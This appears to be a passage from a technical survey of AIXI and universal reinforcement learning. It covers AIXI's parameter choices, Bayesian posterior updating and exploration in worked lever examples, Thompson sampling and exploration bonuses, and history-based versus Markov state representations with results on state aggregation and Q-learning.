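where q runs over the programs consistent with the history, and V^π_q is the total future reward that π earns in q.

Kim and Lee use the name AIXI more broadly, for the optimal policy in a mixture over any countable class of environments with any positive weights. Hutter defines AIXI using a specific class and specific weights.

AIXI cannot be computed, because ξ sums over infinitely many programs and no procedure can decide in general whether a program will ever output the required percepts.

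### Is AIXI parameter-free?

Hutter called the theory "parameterless" in 2000 and "parameter-free" in 2003. This is right in that nothing in the formula describes a particular task, so a designer doesn't have to tell AIXI whether it will play chess or drive a car. But the formula has no definite output until someone chooses a universal machine, the sets of actions and percepts, a horizon or discount, and a rule for breaking ties. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter called it "nearly" parameter-free.

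Hutter defends using an arbitrary universal machine by arguing that AIXI depends on the choice only slightly, since switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant. The objection is that a constant difference in length becomes a multiplicative factor in the weights. If a translator between two machines takes 100 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

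On a deterministic computable sequence, the number of errors Solomonoff's predictor makes is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the universal machine adds at most a constant number of errors. Nobody has found a similar theorem for AIXI, whose actions determine what evidence it will see. An agent that avoids an action because of its initial weights may never find out that the action was good.

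Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, however bad, some universal machine makes AIXI follow it as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. That machine gives a high weight to an environment where any deviation from the policy means zero reward forever. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" because it depends on the choice of machine, a considerable retreat from Hutter's earlier claim that it depends on this choice only "slightly". A natural universal machine would answer this objection, but they saw no prospect of finding one.

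Hutter expects the choice of action and percept sets to introduce no bias if the sets are simple enough, and he suggests using all strings of 2^16 bits. He writes that the natural numbers would be ideal. But an infinite set of actions may have no best member, so using the natural numbers would first require a proof that the maxima exist. Until then, someone has to choose the string length.

Choosing the percepts also means choosing the possible rewards. When percept probabilities sum to 1, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The probabilities under ξ do not sum to 1, however, so shifting the zero point of the reward scale can change the best policy.

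Hutter calls the horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. If the agent's lifetime is known, he considers it the correct horizon. Otherwise he favours weighting the reward in cycle t by 2^(-K(t)), which avoids the hand-picked time scale that ordinary exponential discounting requires. This weight also depends on the choice of universal machine. In 2003 Hutter was unsure whether the horizon would prove to be a marginal or a central issue.

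The rule for breaking ties can affect how much reward AIXI receives, even though it looks like the least important of the four. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) states that the formula "completely and uniquely defines" AIXI's actions, which is true once there is a rule for ties, such as Hutter's suggestion of alphabetical order. Tied actions have the same value under ξ, but not necessarily in the true environment, so the tie doesn't show that any rule will do. Suppose ξ contained only two environments, with equal weight. In one, action A leads to a reward of 1 forever and B to 0 forever, and in the other the rewards are reversed. A and B would tie, and the tie-breaking rule would determine whether the agent received 1 forever or 0 forever in the true environment.

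Leike and Hutter constructed a universal machine that causes this problem throughout an agent's finite lifetime m. When the agent has two possible actions, every program begins with m extra bits. A 1 in position t swaps the two actions in cycle t, and a 0 leaves them unchanged. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the percepts have the same probability whatever the agent does. Every policy is then optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than m bits, and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

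## How planning over a mixture includes learning

AIXI's formula contains no learning step. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter writes that the true environment "is not learned directly, but is replaced by a Bayes-mixture". Yet conditional probability makes an agent that plans with ξ change its predictions as percepts arrive, and expectimax sometimes makes it give up reward to find out which environment it is in.

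### Posterior weights

Each environment ν starts with a prior weight w_ν. After the history h_{<t}, its posterior weight is

w(ν | h_{<t}) = w_ν · ν(e_{<t} || a_{<t}) / ξ(e_{<t} || a_{<t})

The numerator is ν's term in the sum that defines ξ, so the posterior weight is ν's share of the probability that ξ assigns to the percepts so far. These shares sum to 1 even if the prior weights sum to less than 1.

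The probability that ξ gives to the next percept follows by division:

ξ(e_t | h_{<t} a_t) = ξ(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) / ξ(e_{<t} || a_{<t})

= Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e_{<t} || a_{<t}) · ν(e_t | h_{<t} a_t) / ξ(e_{<t} || a_{<t})

= Σ_ν w(ν | h_{<t}) · ν(e_t | h_{<t} a_t)

The second line splits each environment's probability into a factor for the past and a factor for the next percept. The third line is an average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by how well each has predicted so far. So conditioning ξ on the history already applies Bayes' rule.

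A program that approximates the agent may still update the weights explicitly, to avoid reprocessing the whole history in every cycle. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) do this in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* by multiplying each weight by ν(e_t | h_{<t} a_t) / ξ(e_t | h_{<t} a_t) after every percept. In the first section's example of two vending machines, this factor was (3/4) / (1/2) = 3/2 for the better machine.

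When ξ is written as a mixture of programs, the agent learns only by eliminating programs that contradict its observations, as in the earlier example with three programs. The relative weights of the remaining programs never change.

### The value of a policy is an average too

The same averaging applies to values. The value of a policy π under ξ is a sum over future percept sequences, each contributing its total reward times its probability under ξ. That probability is the posterior-weighted average of the probabilities under each ν. Exchanging the order of the two sums gives

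V^π_ξ(h_{<t}) = Σ_ν w(ν | h_{<t}) · V^π_ν(h_{<t})

Hutter calls this property linearity. It means one can evaluate a policy by calculating the reward it would receive in each environment and then averaging.

The optimal value is different, because the agent has to choose one policy for all the environments:

V*_ξ(h_{<t}) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h_{<t}) · V*_ν(h_{<t})

The right side is the expected reward of an agent that learns the true environment before it acts. The difference between the two sides is the value of that information.

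### Two levers

An agent has two levers and lives for m cycles. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B always gives a reward of 1 in environment ν_1 and 0 in environment ν_2. The agent assigns weight 0.3 to ν_1 and 0.7 to ν_2.

The agent learns nothing from pulling A, because both environments predict the same reward. If it pulls B, it learns which environment it is in. A reward of 1 has probability 0.3 under ξ and raises the weight of ν_1 to 0.3 · 1 / 0.3 = 1. A reward of 0 has probability 0.7 and raises the weight of ν_2 to 1.

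If B pays, the agent should pull it in all m - 1 remaining cycles, for a further reward of m - 1. If B pays nothing, the agent should switch to A, for a further reward of 0.5(m - 1). Trying B first is therefore worth

0.3 · (1 + (m - 1)) + 0.7 · (0 + 0.5(m - 1)) = 0.3m + 0.35(m - 1)

Linearity gives the same answer. The policy "try B, then keep whichever lever is better" earns m in ν_1 and 0.5(m - 1) in ν_2, for a weighted average of 0.3m + 0.35(m - 1). Always pulling A earns 0.5m.

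| Lifetime m | Try B first | Always pull A | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | A |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | A |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.50 | B |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.00 | B |
| 10 | 6.15 | 5.00 | B |

Trying B lowers the expected reward in the first cycle by 0.2. In every later cycle the agent then expects 0.65 instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.15, so it needs at least two later cycles to make up for this loss. Pulling A once before trying B lowers the agent's value by 0.15, because it leaves one fewer cycle in which to use the information.

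So with a lifetime of 3 or more, the agent begins with the lever it believes is probably worse, even though the formula has no term for curiosity. Expectimax handles uncertainty about the environment exactly as it handled the hidden coin in the earlier "look or safe" game, because ξ is formally an environment that returns percepts with specified probabilities.

If ν_1 has weight p instead of 0.3, the same calculation shows that the agent tries B when p is greater than 1/(m + 1). Any positive weight is enough if the agent lives long enough, but the required lifetime can be very long. With AIXI's weights, if describing ν_1 took 20 bits more than describing ν_2, the agent would need a lifetime of more than a million cycles. (A later section discusses how to choose the lifetime.)

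This idea is older than AIXI, and Hutter compares the agent to the Bayesian solution of bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payout rates. The player starts with a prior over those rates and maximizes the expected total reward, which determines how much to experiment. The Bayes-optimal policy explores whenever exploring raises its expected reward, and Leike warns against the common shorthand that treats it as pure exploitation, or collecting only the rewards it already knows about.

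### When one pull could end everything

Now suppose that in ν_2, pulling B also ends all future reward from both levers. The agent still learns which environment it is in, but in ν_2 it can no longer use the knowledge. Trying B first is worth

0.3m + 0.7 · 0 = 0.3m

This is less than 0.5m for every m, so no lifetime is long enough to make trying B worthwhile. Waiting doesn't help either, because if the agent pulls A for k cycles and then tries B, its value is 0.5k + 0.3(m - k), which is below 0.5m whenever k is less than m. The agent would try B only if ν_1 had a weight above 1/2.

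If the true environment is ν_1, the agent earns half of what it could have earned, for its whole life. Its rewards from A never tell it so, because they fit ν_1 and ν_2 equally well. But avoiding B is still the right choice given the agent's weights, and an agent that pulled B in ν_2 would lose everything. (Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, in a later section, shows that no agent can avoid every such mistake.)

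### Acting on the most probable environment

A simpler agent would pick the environment with the highest posterior weight and act as if it were true. In the two-lever example, that environment is ν_2, so the agent pulls A. A's rewards leave the weights unchanged, so the agent never tries B, even if its lifetime is a million cycles and there is no danger.

The same agent can also be reckless. Suppose that A gives a reward of 0.9, ν_1 has weight 0.6, and pulling B in ν_2 ends all reward. The most probable environment is now ν_1, so the agent pulls B, which has an expected reward of 0.6m, compared with 0.9m for A. In both cases, the agent ignores what its action would do in the less probable environment.

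Aslanides and colleagues test a related agent based on the principle of minimum description length (MDL), which favours short explanations of the data. *AIXIjs* states that, for deterministic environments, the MDL agent takes the first environment in a fixed order and acts optimally in it until a percept contradicts it. In a deterministic gridworld, where the agent had to find a tile that dispensed rewards, the MDL agent did much better than an agent that planned over a mixture with equal weights. The order happened to begin with environments whose dispenser was near the starting position, so the MDL agent searched there thoroughly, while the mixture agent went deeper into the maze. The result reflects the choice of prior more than the merits of planning with one environment.

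### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling also acts on one environment at a time, but draws it at random according to the posterior weights. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version that follows the optimal policy for the sampled environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of cycles that hold nearly all of the remaining discount weight.

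In the two-lever example, this agent draws ν_1 with probability 0.3 and then pulls B, even when it has only one cycle left and can't use what it learns. If B gives no reward, the agent keeps pulling it until the next draw, whereas the agent that plans over ξ switches after one pull.

Thompson sampling tries B even if B is dangerous in ν_2. The weights don't change while the agent pulls A, so each draw has a 0.3 chance of selecting ν_1. After ten draws, the chance that the agent has not pulled B is 0.7^10, or about 3%. By then it has probably found the better lever if the true environment is ν_1, or lost all future reward if it is ν_2.

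Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean: the expected gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero if the true environment belongs to the countable class it samples from. Bayes-optimal agents don't have this guarantee in general. But the guarantee only compares values from the agent's current history onward. Once B has ended all reward, the best possible value is zero, so the agent counts as optimal. To bound the total reward the agent loses, Leike and colleagues have to assume that it can recover from its mistakes.

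Leike's thesis gives an example where random draws lose a lot of reward even without traps. There are n possible bandits, each with n + 1 arms. The first arm always gives a reward of 1 - ε. One of the other arms, a different one in each bandit, gives 1, and the rest give 0. Take n = 100, ε = 0.01, equal weights and a lifetime of 100 cycles. The Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm and falls short of the best possible total by 1. Thompson sampling draws a bandit at random and acts as if it were the true one, so it tries arm after arm and falls short by about 50.

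The contrast between Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal agent depends on what counts as a single environment. AIXI's class contains the mixture ξ itself, and Leike notes that the prior can give ξ almost all of its weight. Thompson sampling then draws ξ most of the time and behaves like the Bayes-optimal agent.

Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons why Thompson sampling did poorly in their experiments on a 10 × 10 gridworld. The optimal policy for a sampled environment is to walk to one tile and wait there, which is a slow way to search. Their planner also looked only six steps ahead, so the agent did nothing useful when the sampled environment placed the dispenser further away. Part of the gap between this agent and one that plans with the whole mixture comes from the planner. The gap narrowed when both agents had equal computing time, because planning with one environment takes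 less computation than planning with the whole mixture.

### Exploration bonuses

Another approach gives the agent a separate reason to explore. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, calculates how much information it expects to gain by exploring for one effective horizon. If the amount exceeds a threshold, the agent ignores reward for that period and gathers information. Otherwise it chooses its action by planning over ξ. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

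With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the agent's uncertainty about the levers is 0.88 bits, and one pull of B removes all of it. This information gain is the same whether B is harmless or ends all reward in ν_2, and whether the agent will live for one more cycle or a million. Once the threshold falls below 0.88 bits, BayesExp pulls B regardless. The agent that plans over ξ values the same information only for the rewards it makes possible, so its choice depends on the danger and its remaining lifetime.

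Genewein and colleagues draw a similar contrast with bonuses for novel or unpredictable observations. If a third lever gave no reward and displayed random symbols, a bonus for improbable percepts could keep an agent at this lever indefinitely. AIXI would have no reason to pull it unless it gave enough weight to environments in which the symbols help predict rewards.

### What ξ learns about actions the agent takes

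The guarantee about prediction depends on an inequality from the previous section: ξ assigns every percept sequence at least w_μ times the probability that the true environment μ assigns it. The ratio of μ's probability to ξ's therefore never exceeds 1/w_μ.

Each cycle multiplies this ratio by μ(e_t | h_{<t} a_t) / ξ(e_t | h_{<t} a_t). When the two predictions agree, the factor is 1. When they differ, its logarithm is positive on average, because μ generates the percepts, so the ratio tends to grow. But the ratio has a ceiling, which limits how often and how badly the predictions can differ. If the probabilities under μ sum to 1, the result is

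Σ_t E[ Σ_e (μ(e | h_{<t} a_t) - ξ(e | h_{<t} a_t))² ] ≤ ln(1/w_μ) = K(μ) · ln 2

where E is the average over histories that μ and the agent's policy produce. For an environment with a complexity of 300 bits, the bound is about 208, however long the agent lives. An error of at least 0.1 in the probability of some percept adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of cycles with such an error is at most about 20,800.

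Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" because this argument works for any rule that chooses them. Leike proves the corresponding result for values. For every policy π, the difference between V^π_ξ and V^π_μ converges to zero with probability 1 along the histories that π produces in μ. This is called on-policy convergence, and it means that the agent learns the value of the policy it follows. Leike shows that a form of MDL prediction has the same property, so the guarantee is not limited to mixtures.

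### Why untried actions are different

In the dangerous lever example, the agent always pulls A, even when ν_1 is the true environment. From the first cycle on, ξ predicts A's reward of 0.5 with probability 1, so its predictions are perfect for the actions the agent takes. But ξ still gives B only a 0.3 chance of paying, when the true probability is 1, and the posterior weight of ν_1 stays at 0.3 forever.

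The bound permits this because its sum contains one prediction per cycle, the one for the action the agent took. An error about B adds nothing to the sum until the agent pulls B. Convergence of ξ to μ on the agent's own actions therefore requires only that the environments which keep a positive weight agree with μ about what the agent sees, not that the posterior weights settle on μ.

Leike and Hutter use this gap to construct the bad priors mentioned in the previous section. They mix an ordinary ξ with an environment that copies ξ until the agent deviates from a chosen policy, then punishes it. The punishing environment has 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight, or about 99% if ε is 0.01. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture give every percept the same probability, so this share stays the same even after a billion cycles.

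The agent can stop exploring too soon even without a carefully chosen prior. Laurent Orseau proved that every Bayes-optimal agent for the class of all computable environments is permanently suboptimal in some of them, which he called the "good enough effect". Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and a detour that gives no reward for so long that taking it uses up almost all of the agent's remaining value.

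The agent must eventually stop taking the detour. If it took the detour infinitely often, then by on-policy convergence it would come to predict correctly that its value at the start of each detour was close to zero. But because the environment is deterministic, the environment's posterior weight never falls below its prior weight, so the agent always knows of a policy with a value of at least half that prior weight. An optimal planner would choose that policy instead. Now consider a second environment that is identical until the agent stops taking the detour, but in which the detour later leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle. The agent has the same history there, so it makes the same choice and never discovers the reward.

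In one comparison by Aslanides and colleagues, simulated agents that planned over a mixture had also largely stopped exploring after only about 150 cycles. In a larger maze, one such agent settled at a dispenser that gave rewards less often than another it had not found. These agents used short horizons and approximate planning, so the experiments don't measure how soon an exact planner would stop exploring.

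## Histories compared with Markov states

In AIXI's environments, the next observation and reward may depend on anything in the past. Most work in reinforcement learning instead assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. One can write any MDP as a history-based environment. One can also turn any history-based environment into an MDP, but an agent can usually learn nothing from the resulting MDP.

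### From states to histories

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability p(s' r' | s a) that action a in state s leads to state s' and reward r'. The same p applies in every cycle, a property called stationarity. The agent sees the state, so each observation is a state, and the environment's probabilities are

ν(o_t r_t | h_{<t} a_t) = p(o_t r_t | o_{t-1} a_t)

Everything in the history before the latest observation drops out.

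The vending machine from the first section has two states, clear and jammed, and it would be an MDP if a light showed the current state. Without the light, the percept "nothing" may mean a jam or a wasted press of C. But the machine starts clear, jams when V first returns nothing, and clears when C returns a bar, so an agent that remembers its history always knows the state.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state is hidden, and the agent may be unable to determine it even with perfect memory. Suppose there is a 1/2 probability that an earlier customer left the machine jammed. The agent presses C several times and gets nothing.

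| Presses of C without a bar | Probability of a jam | Probability that V now drops a bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 2/3 |

The latest percept is "nothing" in the last three rows, yet the predictions differ, so the agent needs more than the latest percept. The history-based form of a POMDP averages over the hidden states:

ν(e | h a) = Σ_s b(s | h) · p(e | s a)

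Here b(s | h) is the probability of hidden state s after history h. Together, these probabilities form the agent's belief, which contains everything in the history that matters for prediction. The example has only two hidden states, but the belief can take infinitely many values because each further press of C changes it.

Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, lists other summaries that can replace a history. In chess, the board position is enough if the opponent's strategy never changes. In classical physics, two consecutive snapshots are enough because they fix both positions and velocities. For a bandit, counts of past outcomes are enough. Histories also cover cases with no finite set of hidden states. Majeed and Hutter, in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, describe a history-based environment as equivalent to a POMDP with infinitely many hidden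 states.

### The full history as a state

Treating the whole history as the state makes any environment formally Markov. Hutter does this when he relates AIμ to the standard theory. After action a and percept e, the state h becomes the state h a e. The probability of this step depends only on h and a, because h contains the entire past.

The expectimax recursion then looks like the Bellman equation, the central equation for MDPs. The results in this section use geometric discounting, in which each further cycle of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed number γ below 1. The two equations are

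v*(s) = max_a Σ_{s' r'} p(s' r' | s a) [r' + γ v*(s')]

V*(h) = max_a Σ_e ν(e | h a) [r + γ V*(h a e)]

In the first, the same unknowns appear on both sides. For the vending machine with γ = 1/2 and an unlimited lifetime, it gives two equations in two unknowns:

v(clear) = 3/4 · (1 + 1/2 · v(clear)) + 1/4 · 1/2 · v(jammed)

v(jammed) = 1/2 · (1 + 1/2 · v(clear)) + 1/2 · 1/2 · v(jammed)

The solution is 10/7 for a clear machine and 8/7 for a jammed one. The second Bellman equation cannot be solved this way, because its right side always involves a longer history than its left side, so each new equation adds new unknowns. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, therefore calls the history version only "(pseudo)recursive".

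Treating every history as its own state hurts learning more than planning, because the agent visits each state at most once and so gets at most one sample from it. With Markov states, an agent that presses V a thousand times on a clear machine can estimate the probability of a bar to within a few percentage points by counting.

Q-learning, a widely used learning algorithm, fails for the same reason. It keeps a table of estimated values q(s, a) for each action in each state. After each step it moves the entry for the latest state and action partway towards r' + γ max_{a'} q(s', a'), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With histories as states, the entry for the next state still holds its arbitrary initial value, and the agent will never use the updated entry again.

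Keeping only the latest percept would not help the agent with a camera and a screen from the first section. Its lifetime of 2^32 cycles contains about 2^63 pairs of cycles. If its 2^65536 possible action-percept pairs were all equally likely, the chance that at least two cycles matched would be about 2^63 / 2^65536 = 2^(-65473). Real video is much less varied, but Hutter still expects exact repeats to be rare.

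AIXI can learn without repeated states because each of its hypotheses applies to many histories, so evidence from one history can inform its predictions after another. For example, an environment in which V drops a bar with probability 3/4 assigns that probability after every history with a clear machine, and AIXI updates the environment's posterior weight each time it observes the result. This works only if the world's rules are much simpler than the data they produce. Hutter assumes that noise makes the full record of percepts ever more complex while the rules behind it stay comparatively simple.

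### What the history setting gives up

Four assumptions are common in the theory of MDPs, and the history setting makes none of them.

| Assumption | A standard result that relies on it |
|---|---|
| Stationarity: the same probabilities apply in every cycle | Counts of past transitions converge to the true probabilities |
| Full observability: the agent sees the state | Some optimal policy looks only at the latest observation |
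| Recurrence: the agent keeps returning to each state | Q-learning converges to the optimal values |
| Recovery: the agent can get back from any mistake | The agent's average loss per cycle, compared with the best policy, shrinks to zero |

Only the first two are part of the definition of an MDP. A small, fully visible MDP may still contain a trap, like the lever in the previous section that could end all reward. Finding a good set of states therefore doesn't restore recurrence or recovery, which the world either has or lacks. (The next section returns to ergodic MDPs, which have both.)

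Majeed and Hutter cite a 1994 result that in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the best policy, which can use past observations, can be arbitrarily better than the best fixed, deterministic policy that uses only the current observation.

Bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a better-informed one, fail if the agent cannot recover from its mistakes. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) gives an algorithm whose regret after T steps grows in proportion to √T, so the average loss per step falls in proportion to 1/√T. The agent learns from a single stream of experience with no resets. It starts with several maps from histories to states, only some of which produce an MDP. Its regret is measured against an agent that knows the best of those maps and acts optimally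 in the resulting MDP. Such bounds generally also require a limit on how long it takes to get from one state to another, which a trap would violate.

### Choosing states by code length

In 2003 Hutter thought that one could not effectively reduce the space of histories, because he saw no universal measure of similarity between them. In a 2009 paper he proposed using the agent's own experience to choose a reduction. A map φ assigns each history h a state s = φ(h), giving the same state to histories not worth distinguishing. The agent looks for the φ that gives its record of states and rewards the shortest code.

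The code length has a simple formula. For a sequence of n symbols drawn independently from m possible ones, it is about

n · H + (m - 1)/2 · log₂ n

bits. H is the entropy of the observed frequencies, or the average number of bits each symbol needs, and the second term pays for describing the frequencies. In an MDP, the states that follow a given state and action form such a sequence, so one can apply the formula to each state-action pair and add the results. The rewards get a code of the same kind.

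Suppose an agent presses V and C at random on the vending machine for 1,200 cycles, and the results match the probabilities exactly. It presses each button about 400 times when the machine is clear and 200 times when it is jammed.

- With a single state, V pays 300 times out of 600 and C pays 100 times out of 600. Coding the rewards takes about 1,000 bits.
- With the states clear and jammed, only two cases remain uncertain: V on a clear machine (400 presses) and C on a jammed one (200 presses). The total, including the frequencies, is about 560 bits.
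- With every history as its own state, Hutter's "sparse" version of the code spends one bit per state, for each state-action pair, to mark which states followed. That alone comes to about 1,200 · 1,200, or 1.4 million bits.

The criterion picks the two-state map. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* calls the method a scaled-down, practical version of AIXI. Unlike AIXI, the method doesn't have to predict every observation. Hutter notes that tiny details in an image are irrelevant to driving a car but matter a great deal to a buyer checking whether a painting is a copy.

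A search algorithm, not the criterion, has to find the map. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) implements the programme with maps that compute each state from the previous state and the latest observation. *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) instead adapts Q-learning's objective, adding a penalty for model size and optimising the map together with the values.

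### States that need not be Markov

The 2009 criterion favours maps whose states behave like an MDP, but Hutter showed in 2014 that a weaker condition is enough for an agent to act well.

Take any map φ from histories to a finite set of states. If the states are not Markov, the chance of moving from s to s' depends on which history led to s. One can still build an MDP by averaging over those histories:

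p(s' r' | s a) = Σ_h B(h | s a) · μ_φ(s' r' | h a)

Here μ_φ(s' r' | h a) is the true probability that the next percept brings reward r' and leads to state s'. The weights B(h | s a) are positive only for histories that φ maps to s, and they sum to 1. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) calls the result a surrogate MDP.

Hutter's main theorem has one condition. Whenever φ maps two histories to the same state, their optimal values must differ by at most ε for every action:

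|Q*(h, a) - Q*(h̃, a)| ≤ ε

Then, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that follows the surrogate's optimal policy in the real environment loses at most 2ε/(1 - γ)² in value, for any choice of weights B.

The proof is short when ε = 0. All histories in a state have the same values on the left side of the history Bellman equation, so averaging the equation over them with any weights leaves those values unchanged. The averaged equation is the surrogate's Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so the shared values must be that solution. When ε is positive, errors accumulate over future cycles, which gives one factor of 1/(1 - γ). Acting on wrong values in every cycle gives the second.

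Hutter's example has four situations, here called W, X, Y and Z, in which actions make no difference. With γ = 1/2 it looks like this:

| Situation | Reward | Next situation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1/6 | X or Y, equally likely | 2/3 |
| X | 0 | Y | 2/3 |
| Y | 5/6 | W or Z, equally likely | 4/3 |
| Z | 1 | W | 4/3 |

Merging W with X gives a state "low", and merging Y with Z gives a state "high". The next state is low half the time from W but never from X, so the merged process is far from Markov. But W and X have equal values, as do Y and Z, and the surrogate MDP gives exactly 2/3 and 4/3 whatever the relative weights of W and X.

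Merging two situations just because they share the same best action can lead an agent to choose the wrong action. In another of Hutter's examples, action α gives a reward of 1/6 in the first situation and 1 in the second, while β gives 0 and 1/2, so α is better in both. But α always leads to the first situation, while β leads to each with equal probability. If the two situations are merged and each action's rewards are weighted by how often the policy that always takes that action visits each situation, α appears to be worth 1/6 and β 1/4. An agent that cares only about the next reward then chooses β.

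Hutter also considered merging histories that share a best action and have nearly the same optimal value, without requiring the values of the other actions to match. If the optimal values match exactly, the surrogate's policy is optimal. In 2014 he left open whether a small mismatch causes only a small loss. Majeed and Hutter report that, according to the 2016 journal version, a deterministic policy from the surrogate can be arbitrarily bad when the optimal values of merged histories match only approximately.

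### How few states are enough?

The main theorem suggests an extreme choice of map: round the optimal value of every action to a grid, and let the list of rounded values be the state. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) describes the resulting states as the cells of a hypercube with one axis per action. To lose at most ε' in value, the agent needs no more than

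(3 / (ε' (1 - γ)³))^|A|

states, where |A| is the number of actions. The bound holds for every environment, however complicated.

With γ = 0.9, values range from 0 to 10. If the agent tolerates a loss of 1, the bound is 3,000² = 9 million states for two actions and about 6 · 10^34 for ten actions. Hutter's intended agent has as many actions as there are images on a screen, so the bound does not help in getting its states to recur.

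Hutter points out that the construction is also circular. Computing the map requires the optimal values, and an agent that had those could simply take the best action. The theorem still establishes that a small set of states exists, and that an algorithm searching a rich class of maps need not reject the ones that break the Markov property.

Given a map from histories to states, the agent can estimate the surrogate MDP by counting transitions, even if the states are not Markov. Hutter proves that the estimates converge if the agent keeps visiting each state-action pair with a frequency that doesn't fall to zero and the observed transition frequencies approach their average probabilities. The first condition requires states to recur, although no history ever repeats.

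### Q-learning and merged actions

Majeed and Hutter's work on Q-learning gives a matching result for an agent that doesn't build a model. They prove that its table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- All histories in the same state have exactly the same optimal value for each action.
- The agent can reach every state from every other, whatever policy it follows.
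- Rewards are bounded.
- The step sizes for each state-action pair shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.

Each history defines its own average update to the table. Under the first condition, all these updates pull the table towards the same values and shrink the largest error by at least the same factor γ, so their order doesn't matter. The condition is also necessary, because one table entry cannot equal two different optimal values. (Without it, the table may still settle, but on other numbers.)

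Majeed and Hutter tested this on the W, X, Y, Z example with γ = 0.9. Averaged over 40 runs, Q-learning's estimates started at 8 and 3 and approached the true values of about 4.74 and 5.26. In a second test, the agent had to enter the right key in each of three states. The chance that the machine accepted it depended on the share of keys accepted over the entire history. No finite set of hidden states describes this process, but Q-learning found the right values.

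Exact equality is a demanding condition. In the second test, Majeed and Hutter made the rewards depend on the acceptance probability in just the way needed to cancel its effect on the optimal values, and there is little reason to expect such a cancellation outside a designed example. The convergence proof needs values that match exactly, but extreme aggregation produces states whose values match only approximately. Majeed and Hutter leave the approximate case open and note that Q-learning can diverge with other kinds of approximation.

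Their work on homomorphisms merges actions as well as histories. In a maze that is nearly symmetric about a diagonal, moving up from one cell corresponds to moving right from its mirror image, so the agent can treat them as one state-action pair. If the state depends only on the history, and any two merged pairs have optimal values within ε of each other, the policy from the surrogate MDP loses at most 4ε/(1 - γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the policy could lose up to 4 out of a possible 10, so the guarantee is weak unless ε is very small.

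### When the world is larger than the agent

Using full histories spares the designer from choosing a state representation, which could be wrong. If the world is a small MDP, AIXI's mixture still contains it, with a large weight if its rules are short. An advantage of states is that agents with limited memory can use them. Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, observe that most practical algorithms for POMDPs either cut the history to a fixed window or compress it with a recurrent neural network, and that the compressed state is generally not Markov.

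Several recent papers on continual learning, the study of agents that never stop adapting, start from histories for a different reason. They argue that a real agent is much smaller than its world. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as a finite part of a larger computation, like a patch of cells in Conway's Game of Life, where a grid of cells updates by fixed local rules. It proves that such an agent faces a POMDP with a countably infinite set of states. Adding memory doesn't change this, because the world that computes the agent always has more capacity than the agent.

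This supports using histories to describe the problem, since it gives no reason to expect a finite set of states to capture the whole world. It also counts against AIXI as a model of the agent, because AIXI stores its entire history and has unlimited computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that an agent of limited capacity does worse if it stops learning. But their proof concerns an objective they call interactivity, which rewards behaviour that keeps becoming more complex while remaining predictable from past experience. An agent that maximises ordinary reward in an easy part of a large world might lose nothing if it stopped learning.

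Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reject four conventions of the field: MDPs, optimal policies, expected total reward as the main measure of success, and tests divided into episodes. AIXI does without MDPs and episodes but depends on optimal policies and expected total reward. Still, one common objection to optimal policies doesn't apply to it. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, objects that an agent that has found its optimal policy would use it indefinitely without further learning. That objection applies to a policy that maps states to actions. AIXI's policy is fixed too, but it maps histories to actions, so the agent keeps responding to new evidence for as long as it runs.

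A limited agent also needs a standard it can meet. According to *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021), assessing a near-optimal policy in a complex environment can take an arbitrarily long or even infinite time. The paper therefore also compares the agent with a chosen class of policies. As the agent gains experience, it can do well against policies that take longer to assess.

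## Bayes-optimal agents over other classes of environments

AIXI belongs to a large family of agents. To build another member, choose a finite or countably infinite class M of environments, give each environment ν in M a positive weight w_ν so that the weights sum to 1, and form the mixture

ξ_M(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) = Σ_{ν in M} w_ν · ν(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t})
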